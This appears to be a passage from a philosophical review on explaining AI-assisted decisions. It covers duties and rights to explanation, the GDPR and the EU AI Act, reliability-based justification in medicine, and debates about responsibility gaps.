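Coeckelbergh argues that affected people are owed reasons out of respect for them as autonomous and social beings. Brand and Nannini (2023) offer a fuller argument in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, based on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's work. They hold that a moral duty must bind both parties, so each must be able to imagine changing places with the other. A business owner who demands that a bank judge her loan application on its merits has to accept that she would owe applicants the same if she worked there. An AI system cannot change places with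 a borrower in this way, so the duty to give reasons stays with the bank's staff.

### How this changes what a good explanation is

An explanation for the affected person has to address what she wants to know, whereas one meant only for the decision-maker could be written for a trained specialist. Coeckelbergh cited research showing that people seldom give or expect a complete chain of causes, and instead select a few and fit them to what they think the listener already believes. This makes the standard easier to meet, since nobody should expect more of people who use AI than of anyone else. But Coeckelbergh doubted that software could understand a listener well enough to do this, and so wanted people to do the explaining, using systems transparent enough to support them. Language models can now adapt an explanation to the person asking, which weakens this practical objection, but a chatbot's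 explanation still doesn't meet the moral requirement that a person answer for the decision.

Herbert needs an explanation before he decides, whereas April needs one afterwards, while she can still challenge the result. She may not ask for months, so someone has to keep a record of what the system recommended and which data it used. In high-frequency trading and some military uses, decisions happen too fast for anyone to ask why in time. Coeckelbergh suggests that society should consider whether to allow so much automation in these areas.

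Coeckelbergh also asks whether people need explanations or reasons. Suppose a bank refuses a customer credit and tells her that her score fell because she had moved house three times in two years. Her moves are a cause of the lower score, but they do not justify the refusal, since she can still ask why moving house should count against her. If the bank replies that frequent movers default more often, that is a justification, which she can dispute. But if she has moved only once, she needs to know the cause to correct the mistake.

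### Whether there is a right to an explanation

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations, which is a stronger claim than that explanations would be good to give. The argument uses a theory on which rights protect important interests from serious threats, provided the protection is not too burdensome. The relevant interest is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to deal with, and opaque decisions threaten it. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to "rule-based" explanations, both causal and normative. Roughly, a rejected applicant should be able to learn which rules led to her rejection and what is supposed to justify them.

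In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts that a right must be worth the burden it imposes, but doubts that a right to explanation can be. People want explanations of automated decisions for transparency, to check that the decisions are fair, to keep some control over their own lives, and to find out whether a system is harming society. Taylor proposes that explaining a decision means identifying a "difference maker", a factor without which the decision would have been different, and choosing one that suits the purpose of the person asking.

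For example, a mortgage applicant may learn that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. This is enough if she only wants to know what to change. If she wants to know whether the decision was fair, she must also find out why loan history counts. It may be a good sign of responsible borrowing, or it may count only because it goes with being well off, in which case using it could entrench inequality. Taylor argues that in such cases people need a reason explanation, and sees three obstacles to a right to one:

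- In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify the difference makers reliably.
- It may make no sense to ask software for its reasons, any more than to ask a cloud why it rained on you.
- The right would require far more openness from banks, hospitals and police forces than anyone ever demanded of actuaries or bank managers.

Taylor therefore suggests judging automated decisions by their outcomes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an automated calculation replaced final exams for many British pupils and gave lower grades to those at underperforming schools. People could object to that pattern without asking for the reasons behind the algorithm's grades. But Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the original purposes. It serves the individual worst, because a pupil who knows that the calculation disadvantaged schools like hers still does not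 know whether it lowered her own grade.

Taylor's second obstacle also matters less if the reasons are supposed to come from people. The bank chose to use the system and can say why it thinks loan history is a fair test. Taylor considers the idea that a system might have its owner's reasons "by proxy", and replies that companies usually hide those reasons too. But a right to an explanation could force them to be more open. The case is harder if the system learned to use loan history without anyone at the bank choosing it. Even then, the bank can investigate whether the pattern is a fair basis for lending and stop using it if it is not. It can only do this if it can discover what the system is doing, so the first obstacle is the most serious one.

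Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue more broadly that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no right to one, even when a public office has made a decision about them. They also reject arguments from public reason, the idea that those who hold political power must justify its use in terms that citizens can accept. Da Silva likewise finds that appeals to public reason do not support requiring medical AI to be explainable. By contrast, Seth Lazar, whose work Taylor discusses, holds a view about power in general, that people must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately and need explanations to do this.

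According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. This is a good objection to a right to have every automated output explained. It is weaker against the right Vredenburgh defends, which depends on a particular interest and is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere.

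### Justifying the decision instead

Perhaps April is owed a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of the output. Babic and colleagues, who hold that a justification needs only normative reasons, conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) define justifiability in *All you need is…. justification* as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They argue that justifiability is better than transparency for ensuring that similar cases are treated alike, making AI trustworthy, letting people challenge decisions, and helping them plan how to avoid bad ones. For example, a bank might show a refused borrower that the repayments would exceed her spare income. She could then check the figures, argue that the limit is too strict, or pay off other debts without knowing how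 the software works.

A justification may also have to suit the person who receives it. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that medical decisions must be compatible with the patient's own values and preferences. Suppose a system recommends the operation that gives a singer the best chance of survival, but the operation would damage her voice. Even a complete explanation of how the system works cannot show that the operation is right for her. Her doctor has to find out how much her voice matters to her.

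But a good justification can hide a mistake. The bank's system might have refused a borrower because someone had entered another customer's debts under her name. If the bank then justified the refusal by arguing that her income was too low, she might spend months disputing the income limit while the error stayed in her file. Justifying each decision separately also does little to show that similar cases are treated alike. An employer could find a respectable reason for rejecting each woman who applies while overlooking the same weakness in men. Affected people therefore often need to know what caused a decision as well as what justifies it, particularly when they suspect an error or discrimination.

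### Answering with reasons for relying on the system

Suppose Herbert tells April that he doesn't know why the system ranked her low. He says he checked that her details were correct and followed the ranking because tests show that the system predicts job performance better than he does. Has he answered her if he gives his own reasons for following the ranking but doesn't explain the ranking itself?

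Brand and Nannini think that a person who endorses opaque advice can only say that "the AI said so", and that she is then acting as the system's instrument and not as a free agent. This is too harsh, because Herbert can defend the principle he has adopted of following the better-tested judge unless he sees a reason not to. Doctors do much the same when they act on a blood test without knowing its chemistry, and few patients feel wronged by this.

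However, patients and job applicants usually want to know different things. The patient wants to know whether she has the disease, and a reliable test gives her good evidence. April wants to know what counted against her. Herbert has answered for relying on the system, but he hasn't told her why she was rejected. He could send the same reply to every rejected applicant, and nothing in it would help April correct a mistake, dispute a criterion or improve her next application.

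People do sometimes accept this kind of answer when the advice comes from a human expert. If Herbert had relied on an outside assessor, he might not know her reasoning either, but April could ask the assessor. With a black box, there may be nobody else to ask. (On theories of strict answerability, Herbert could owe April an answer even if he couldn't have known that he was harming her, but owing an answer does not supply him with one.)

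Herbert can do better if he has his own reasons for the decision itself, as *Accuracy is not all you need!* recommends. If he rejected April because the job requires experience she lacks, he can tell her so. But if he followed the ranking and looked for a reason afterwards, he is giving her a post-hoc justification of his own.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these claims legal rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful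 information about the logic involved".

The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears in the GDPR only in Recital 71, and recitals help people interpret an EU law but don't impose requirements. Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2019, Coeckelbergh thought it gave people only a right to information.

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that implied very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough,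 but Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling.

When CK challenged this, a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

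The Court of Justice instead held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation". A complex formula or an account of every step would not satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the score she had received, the agency would have to explain the difference. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

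Much like Coeckelbergh, the Court reasons that CK needs an explanation because she cannot effectively contest a decision she does not understand. Baum and colleagues objected that a counterfactual explanation would not tell Herbert how the system had used a fact, but such an explanation may tell CK enough to challenge her score. The words "actually applied" also mean that she is owed a faithful explanation, one that reports what produced the output, rather than a good argument for refusing her that was composed afterwards. But the ruling does not require the agency to show that its criteria are a fair basis for refusing someone a phone contract, so CK gets the causal part of what Vredenburgh thinks she is owed but not the normative part.

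Article 22 is also a poor fit for AI-assisted decisions, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court narrowed this loophole in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender therefore cannot easily escape the rule by having a clerk sign each refusal. But Article 22 probably does not apply if the clerk really weighs the score against other evidence, so it gives the least help to people whose cases get a proper human review.

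The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A Council draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force.

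### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits AI-assisted decisions better because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

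This puts the duty on those who made the decision, as Coeckelbergh would. April could ask Herbert's company what part the ranking played in the decision and what else counted. The article does not clearly entitle her to know how the system produced the ranking, so the company might try to comply by giving Herbert's reasons for relying on the system. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful, that consumers can act on them, and that they lead to enforcement and redress.

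Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in employment, education, policing and access to essential services. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so it leaves out much diagnostic software.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 13 on transparency and Article 14 on human oversight. The main dates, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the regulation set out, are now as follows:

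| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems for making child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

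Article 86 is in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists hiring systems, and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to.

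Except for systems intended for public authorities, high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer that keeps its old hiring software unchanged may therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

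## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some philosophers think Herbert's evidence from tests of the system matters more than an explanation of its ranking, because people lose more from bad decisions than from unexplained ones. They think responsible use of a system depends mainly on good evidence that it works, even if nobody can explain its outputs.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

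In *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) defends this view by comparing black-box diagnosis with ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. They could prescribe these drugs responsibly because they had good evidence that the drugs helped.

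London agrees that some experts should be able to explain their recommendations. Structural engineers can say why a bridge needs a particular design because they have detailed mathematical models of how structures behave under load. Medical knowledge is much patchier. London cites Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only theory, and who warned against demanding explanations in every subject.

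In medicine, a convincing explanation can be dangerous. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They had to stop the trial early because more people in this group than in the control group were getting cancer and dying. A surgeon who recommended a radical mastectomy could give her patient a clear and sincere explanation, but the patient would have been better off with evidence from a trial.

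London therefore thinks accuracy should usually come first. A less accurate system misses more disease, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the loss. Accuracy is also easier to measure in software than in doctors, whose clinical judgement rests on associations that other people often cannot inspect.

*The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. A randomised drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better than patients who don't. Developers, however, usually test a diagnostic system by comparing its answers with known diagnoses in data they kept out of its training. A high score doesn't show that patients do better once doctors use the system, because that also depends on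 how doctors and patients respond to its advice. To be consistent, a hospital should want evidence about patients' health as well as the system's accuracy.

London discusses a case reported by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given to asthma.

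A test on past records could not have revealed this danger, since the asthmatic patients in those records had received the extra care too. A trial on new patients might have revealed it, but only by putting them at risk. So being able to look inside a model can be valuable even to someone who cares only about results.

### What counts as evidence of reliability

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a theory of when doctors may believe a black box. They call it "computational reliabilism", after reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In their example, doctors are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a system if the system reliably gets doses right, even when they can't follow the calculation.

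A run of good results could be luck, so doctors need evidence that the system will go on working. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability, which Durán and Formanek first proposed for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or comes from a flaw such as a poor simplification.
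- **Track record:** people keep a history of where the system has succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists evaluate the system and its results.

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies from place to place. Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A doctor therefore needs evidence about how a system performs in her own hospital.

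Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations can't replace evidence of reliability. A heat map meant to show how a black box reached its diagnosis comes from another algorithm, and a doctor needs a reason to trust that algorithm too. But researchers can test an explanation method, for example by changing a feature it marks as important and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators. At one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

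Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result but does not settle what she should do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. The doctors can agree about the risk and still disagree about which course is safer. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a person must make this judgement and can be accountable for it, just as doctors are accountable for how they use MRI scanners that they don't fully understand.

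Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that validation is not always enough. In one example, a system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the system is accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranked this treatment highest. Holm thinks the doctor and patient need to know this to decide together, although validation alone may be enough for other medical decisions.

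Better outputs could meet some of this patient's needs. If the system gave the chance of survival and the likely side effects for each treatment, she could compare the treatments according to her own values without knowing how it calculated the figures. If it only ranks the treatments, she can't do this, because someone has already decided how much survival should count against everything else.

### Taking responsibility for an opaque tool

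A doctor who doesn't understand an MRI scanner can rely on engineers who do. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that black boxes lack this kind of support. In scientific research, people constantly depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Like many philosophers, she holds that scientists must therefore trust one another. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because only someone who can take responsibility for their actions can betray it.

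On this view, a scientist may use an instrument she doesn't understand if somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves her trust. Nobody can do this for many modern AI systems, because their computations are too fast and complex for any human to follow. Koskinen concludes that no one can take "full, informed responsibility" for the choices built into such a system, including value judgements.

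Koskinen accepts that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use these tools, but objects that it ignores the difference between trust and reliance. She also describes a small, colourful patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. Anyone can print the patch and place it in a scene, and classifiers will then label a photograph of the scene as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Even the researchers don't entirely understand why. Developers can guard against this fault now that they know about it, but a good test record doesn't rule out faults that nobody has looked for.

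Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen asks too much by assuming that taking full responsibility for a system requires understanding everything relevant that happens inside it. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it works reliably and follows accepted procedures. Peters compares this to parents, who are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does though they don't fully understand the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own brains either, so by Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters adds that this standard would let developers deny responsibility for a product by pointing out that nobody understands it.

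In a response that Peters quotes, Koskinen distinguishes "informed epistemic responsibility" from moral and legal responsibility. Someone who takes informed epistemic responsibility for a classification must be able to explain the criteria behind it if asked. Developers may be morally responsible for releasing a tool even if they cannot explain the criteria behind its classifications. This distinction answers the worry about excuses and weakens the comparison with parents, who may have to pay for a broken window even if they cannot say why their child threw the stone.

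Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists rarely meet such a strict standard themselves. A neuroradiologist who suspects Alzheimer's disease might point to plaques on a brain scan and mention her training and her record of accurate diagnoses. These are good reasons but not a complete account of what happened in her brain. Peters thinks explanation methods can offer something similar for AI. Developers can check these explanations, for example by comparing several methods or by masking the highlighted features to see whether the output changes. Some uncertainty would remain, and Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees that reflect it.

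Peters seems right about blame. John can be to blame for starting the treadmill under Mary even if he doesn't know how its motor works, as long as he could have foreseen that she might fall. Similarly, a doctor can be accountable for using a system if she knows what it is for, how often it fails and what happens to patients when it does. Koskinen's standard is closer to answerability, since it requires someone who can say why a case received a particular label. But Peters doesn't claim that reliability is enough. Peters's conditions for trusting developers include explanations that are understandable and "sufficiently faithful" to what the system did.

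### Whether people are just as opaque

Peters's point about the neuroradiologist is part of a wider dispute. If people can't observe how their own minds work, it may be unfair to demand more transparency from software. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the "equal opacity argument" and attributes versions of it to Zerilli and colleagues and to Cameron Buckner.

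Supporters of this view cite experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues on "choice blindness". Participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. If Herbert is like them, his explanation of why he turned April down may also be one he made up afterwards without realising it.

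Koskinen answers that science doesn't depend on scientists' reports about their own thinking. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she must support it with evidence that others can examine. A black box's classification may have no such independent support. This is a good answer for science, but Herbert's hunches about candidates often have no independent support either.

Peters's 2022 paper argues instead that people tend to live up to the reasons they give. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, participants who saw the same pair of faces again kept choosing the one they had defended. In a similar experiment about political statements, the changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them. Giving a reason commits a person to acting on it, and others will criticise her if she doesn't.

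A judge who says that she goes by age when predicting reoffending has some reason to start doing so, even if she didn't before, because lawyers can hold her to it in the next case. Post-hoc explanations of an AI system don't normally change its behaviour in this way. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate explanation method wrongly reports that it uses age. The system will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

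This is an advantage of human decision-makers, though it helps future applicants more than April. If Herbert says he rejected April for lack of experience, he will find it harder to hire someone less experienced next week, but that may not be why he rejected her. In later replies to Koskinen, Peters grants that researchers can regulate themselves in a way that explanation methods can't, but points out that developers can correct a system from outside. Showing that people are opaque also doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Employers use structured interviews and second opinions partly because they don't fully trust people's accounts of their own judgement.

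### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to the requirement, found in many ethics guidelines, that AI be explainable. Robbins argues that the need for an explanation applies to individual decisions, not to the system making them, and depends on the harm a decision can cause. A father may demand a reason when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to require that children be explainable in general.

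Many uses of AI are like the dancing. When a bank's software flags a card payment as possible fraud, the bank blocks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so she can correct a mistake herself. Another system listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to Robbins, it is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks that people should judge such a system by its accuracy, and that it can't make things worse because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. But operators might come to assume that all is well whenever the system raises no alarm, as Robbins admits in a footnote, and a caller could then be worse off.

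Some decisions, such as refusing a loan, do require an explanation. Robbins argues that a bank able to judge such an explanation would not need machine learning. Suppose a system's explanation for refusing an applicant is that he is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A bank employee can reject this explanation only if she knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank already knows that, it can write them into ordinary software as explicit rules, such as limits on debt and rent relative to income.

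An explanation might instead reveal something new. If it showed that a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, doctors could investigate whether that colour really is a sign of the disease. Robbins agrees that this would be useful, but says doctors could then add eye colour to their own rules. Until they had investigated it, the explanation would not justify any particular diagnosis.

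People can recognise an unacceptable consideration without having a full list of acceptable ones, so the catch is less serious than it looks. A bank employee doesn't need a complete theory of lending to reject an applicant's height as a reason. Even with a full list of acceptable considerations, the bank would still have to work out how much each should count and how they interact. Machine learning may be able to do this from thousands of past loans better than a person writing rules by hand.

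### Outputs that nobody can check

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) distinguishes outputs that people can check independently from those they can't. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy to settle the question, so Robbins sees no ethical need to know which features of the mole led to the classification. An explanation might still interest researchers, who could use it to find new signs of skin cancer.

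This works better when the system flags a problem than when it finds none. If the system wrongly classifies a cancerous mole as harmless, the doctor will probably not order a biopsy, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the cancer has spread. Robbins (2019) notes that one such system performed poorly on dark skin, and treats this as a problem of accuracy, not explanation. That seems right, but it means the hospital has to test the system on the patients it clears as well as those it flags.

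The check also has to address the right question. Robbins says people can verify a facial recognition match by comparing the faces or looking at the person's identity papers. In Fargo, those checks might have confirmed only that the face on the fake card was Angela Lipps's, not that she had used the card.

If a system picks the "best" candidate for a job, no test like a biopsy can show whether it was right. The new employee may do well, but someone the company rejected might have done better. Reasonable people also disagree about what makes a candidate good, so judging the choice means judging the considerations behind it. Robbins argues that existing post-hoc methods can't provide the explanation people need in such cases, even though this is where an explanation seems most useful. Using these methods is like asking outsiders who can't speak to a hiring committee to guess why it chose someone.

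Robbins also responds to the point about unacceptable considerations, arguing that a system may rely on a proxy for race that nobody would recognise, such as an unusual combination of other facts. An explanation that mentions nothing suspicious therefore doesn't show that the system is fair, but one that mentions a familiar proxy, such as April's postcode, is still useful.

Robbins recommends avoiding black boxes wherever people need to understand the reasons for a decision. Defenders of reliability should take this seriously, because a track record is also hardest to obtain in these cases. A company can see how well the people it hires perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If the system consistently undervalues people like April, the company's records may not show it. The company can still compare rejection rates across groups or rerun applications under different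 names. These tests can reveal some kinds of discrimination, but not whether April was the best candidate.

### What a track record settles

When people can find out the right answer, they can calculate how informative a track record is. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a mole is malignant. She is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives the first column of figures below. The second column is for patients on whom the system is right only 60% of the time, while she is still right 80% of the time.

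| Outcome | System 90% accurate | System 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Only the system is right | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Only the doctor is right | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Both are wrong | 0.02 | 0.08 |

When the doctor and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. With the 90% figure, they disagree in 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26 of cases, and the system is right in 0.18/0.26 of these, or about 69%. A doctor who knows nothing else about the case therefore has a good reason to accept the system's answer, so her choice is not arbitrary in the way that Baum and colleagues feared. When the two agree, their answer is right about 97% of the time.

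But these figures could mislead her about a particular patient. If he belongs to the group in the second column, the system is right in only about 27% of disagreements (0.12/0.44), so she should usually keep her own answer. Suppose this group makes up a tenth of her patients and the system is right 90% of the time overall. Following it for everyone except this group would make her right 92% of the time.

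She can make this improvement without an explanation if the hospital records the system's results separately for each group, has enough cases, and thinks to compare the right groups. An explanation could suggest which groups to compare, as the weight on asthma did in the pneumonia case.

The independence assumption also matters, because a system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may repeat their mistakes. Suppose the doctor and the system are wrong together in 8% of cases instead of 2%, while each one's overall accuracy stays the same. The system would then be right in about 86% of disagreements, and an answer they agreed on would be right only 91% of the time. When a system is trained on the judgements of similar doctors, its agreement with a doctor is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

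The doctor may also know something about the case that the averages leave out. If she is right 95% of the time when a mole looks clear to her, and the system is still right 90% of the time on those moles, the system will be right in only about 32% of the cases where she and the system disagree.

An explanation can add information about a single case in a similar way. Suppose a heat map shows that the system relied mainly on the skin around the mole. In the original example, the odds in a disagreement are 0.18 to 0.08 in the system's favour, or 2.25 to 1. The heat map should lead the doctor to reject the system's answer only if this pattern is more than 2.25 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. If it appears in 30% of the disagreements where the system is wrong and 10% of those where it is right, the chance that the system is right falls to about 43%. The doctor therefore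 needs a track record for the explanations too, because somebody has to collect those percentages.

Herbert does not need statistics if an explanation reveals a plain mistake, such as a wrong figure for April's experience, because he can infer little about her application from the system's accuracy on correctly entered ones.

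## The view that people are responsible with or without an explanation

A doctor who relies on a system because of its good record will sometimes accept its mistakes. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. A black-box system, which diagnoses such tumours more accurately than he does, classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has perhaps disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have stood by his own diagnosis.

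Baum and colleagues' reasoning implies that he may not be directly responsible for his choice, because he had no explanation he could have used to decide which diagnosis to believe. Other philosophers think the missing explanation excuses much less. Some deny that such cases leave a responsibility gap. Others accept that nobody may be to blame, but argue that people still owe the family something or can choose to take responsibility.

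### Control over a risk

Matthias and Sparrow argued that people cannot control what a self-directing machine does. Johannes Himmelreich replies that someone who does not control a particular harm may still control the risk of harm. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, present this distinction as his way of avoiding the responsibility gap. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She does not control which target it bombs, but she does control whether there is a risk of it bombing anything, because it will bomb nothing unless she gives the order. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to satisfy the control condition for responsibility.

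The radiologist has more control than the commander, since he sees the system's answer and can recommend a biopsy anyway. He also knows that the system sometimes misses cancers. Like the hunter who fires into a bush, he knowingly took a risk he could have avoided, but he had a good reason to take it that the hunter lacked, because the system is more likely to be right than he is.

Lang and colleagues consider the objection that the doctor gave up his suspicions too quickly. They reply that he knew the system was more accurate and had no way to find out why it disagreed with him, so it is hard to see what else anyone could expect of him. This is a good defence of his belief that the system was right, but a weaker one of his decision not to recommend a biopsy, because a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. He could have thought the system was probably right and still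 recommended one. If he should have, he is to blame in the ordinary way, with or without an explanation. The rest of this section assumes, as Lang and colleagues do, that deferring was reasonable.

### Whether anything is missing

Ezio Di Nucci, whose view Lang and colleagues discuss, holds that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the result. If a hospital uses AI to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources, its staff are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a weighted dartboard. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist weighed his judgement against the system's rather than simply delegating the task, so the two worked together, and it would be strange to hold him solely responsible for a joint result. But people who weigh evidence and reach a conclusion are usually responsible for that conclusion, so the reply shows only that others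 may be responsible too.

Another way to deny the gap is to say that nobody did anything wrong. A hospital might accept a system that is right 97.5% of the time, just as a factory's customer may accept that 2.5% of the goods will be defective. A doctor who follows the system would then be meeting the standard of care even when a patient is harmed. Lang and colleagues object that this argument assumes the accepted standard is morally good enough. Yet they too regard the radiologist as blameless. They disagree with this view mainly about whether anyone still owes the family something when nobody is at fault.

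In *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, Giubilini suggests that talk of responsibility gaps in medicine reveals professional obligations that exist independently of the technology. A patient whose doctor misses a tumour without using a computer also expects the doctor to meet her, tell her the truth and arrange further care.

### An old dispute about responsibility

Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about AI to a dispute that followed P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On one view, a person is responsible if she has certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, and others should hold her responsible only if she has them. On the other view, which many philosophers find in Strawson, the practice of holding people responsible comes first. Being responsible means being an appropriate target of resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes.

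Oimann and Tollon sort seven writers on AI by these views. All those who believe there is a gap start from capacities, and the two who start from practices, Daniel Tigard and Coeckelbergh, deny it. Tigard's argument depends on treating responsibility as a set of flexible practices instead of a single status, so if one response doesn't fit, others may. For example, the family may have no grounds to resent the radiologist, but they can still ask him for his reasons or ask the hospital to change its procedures.

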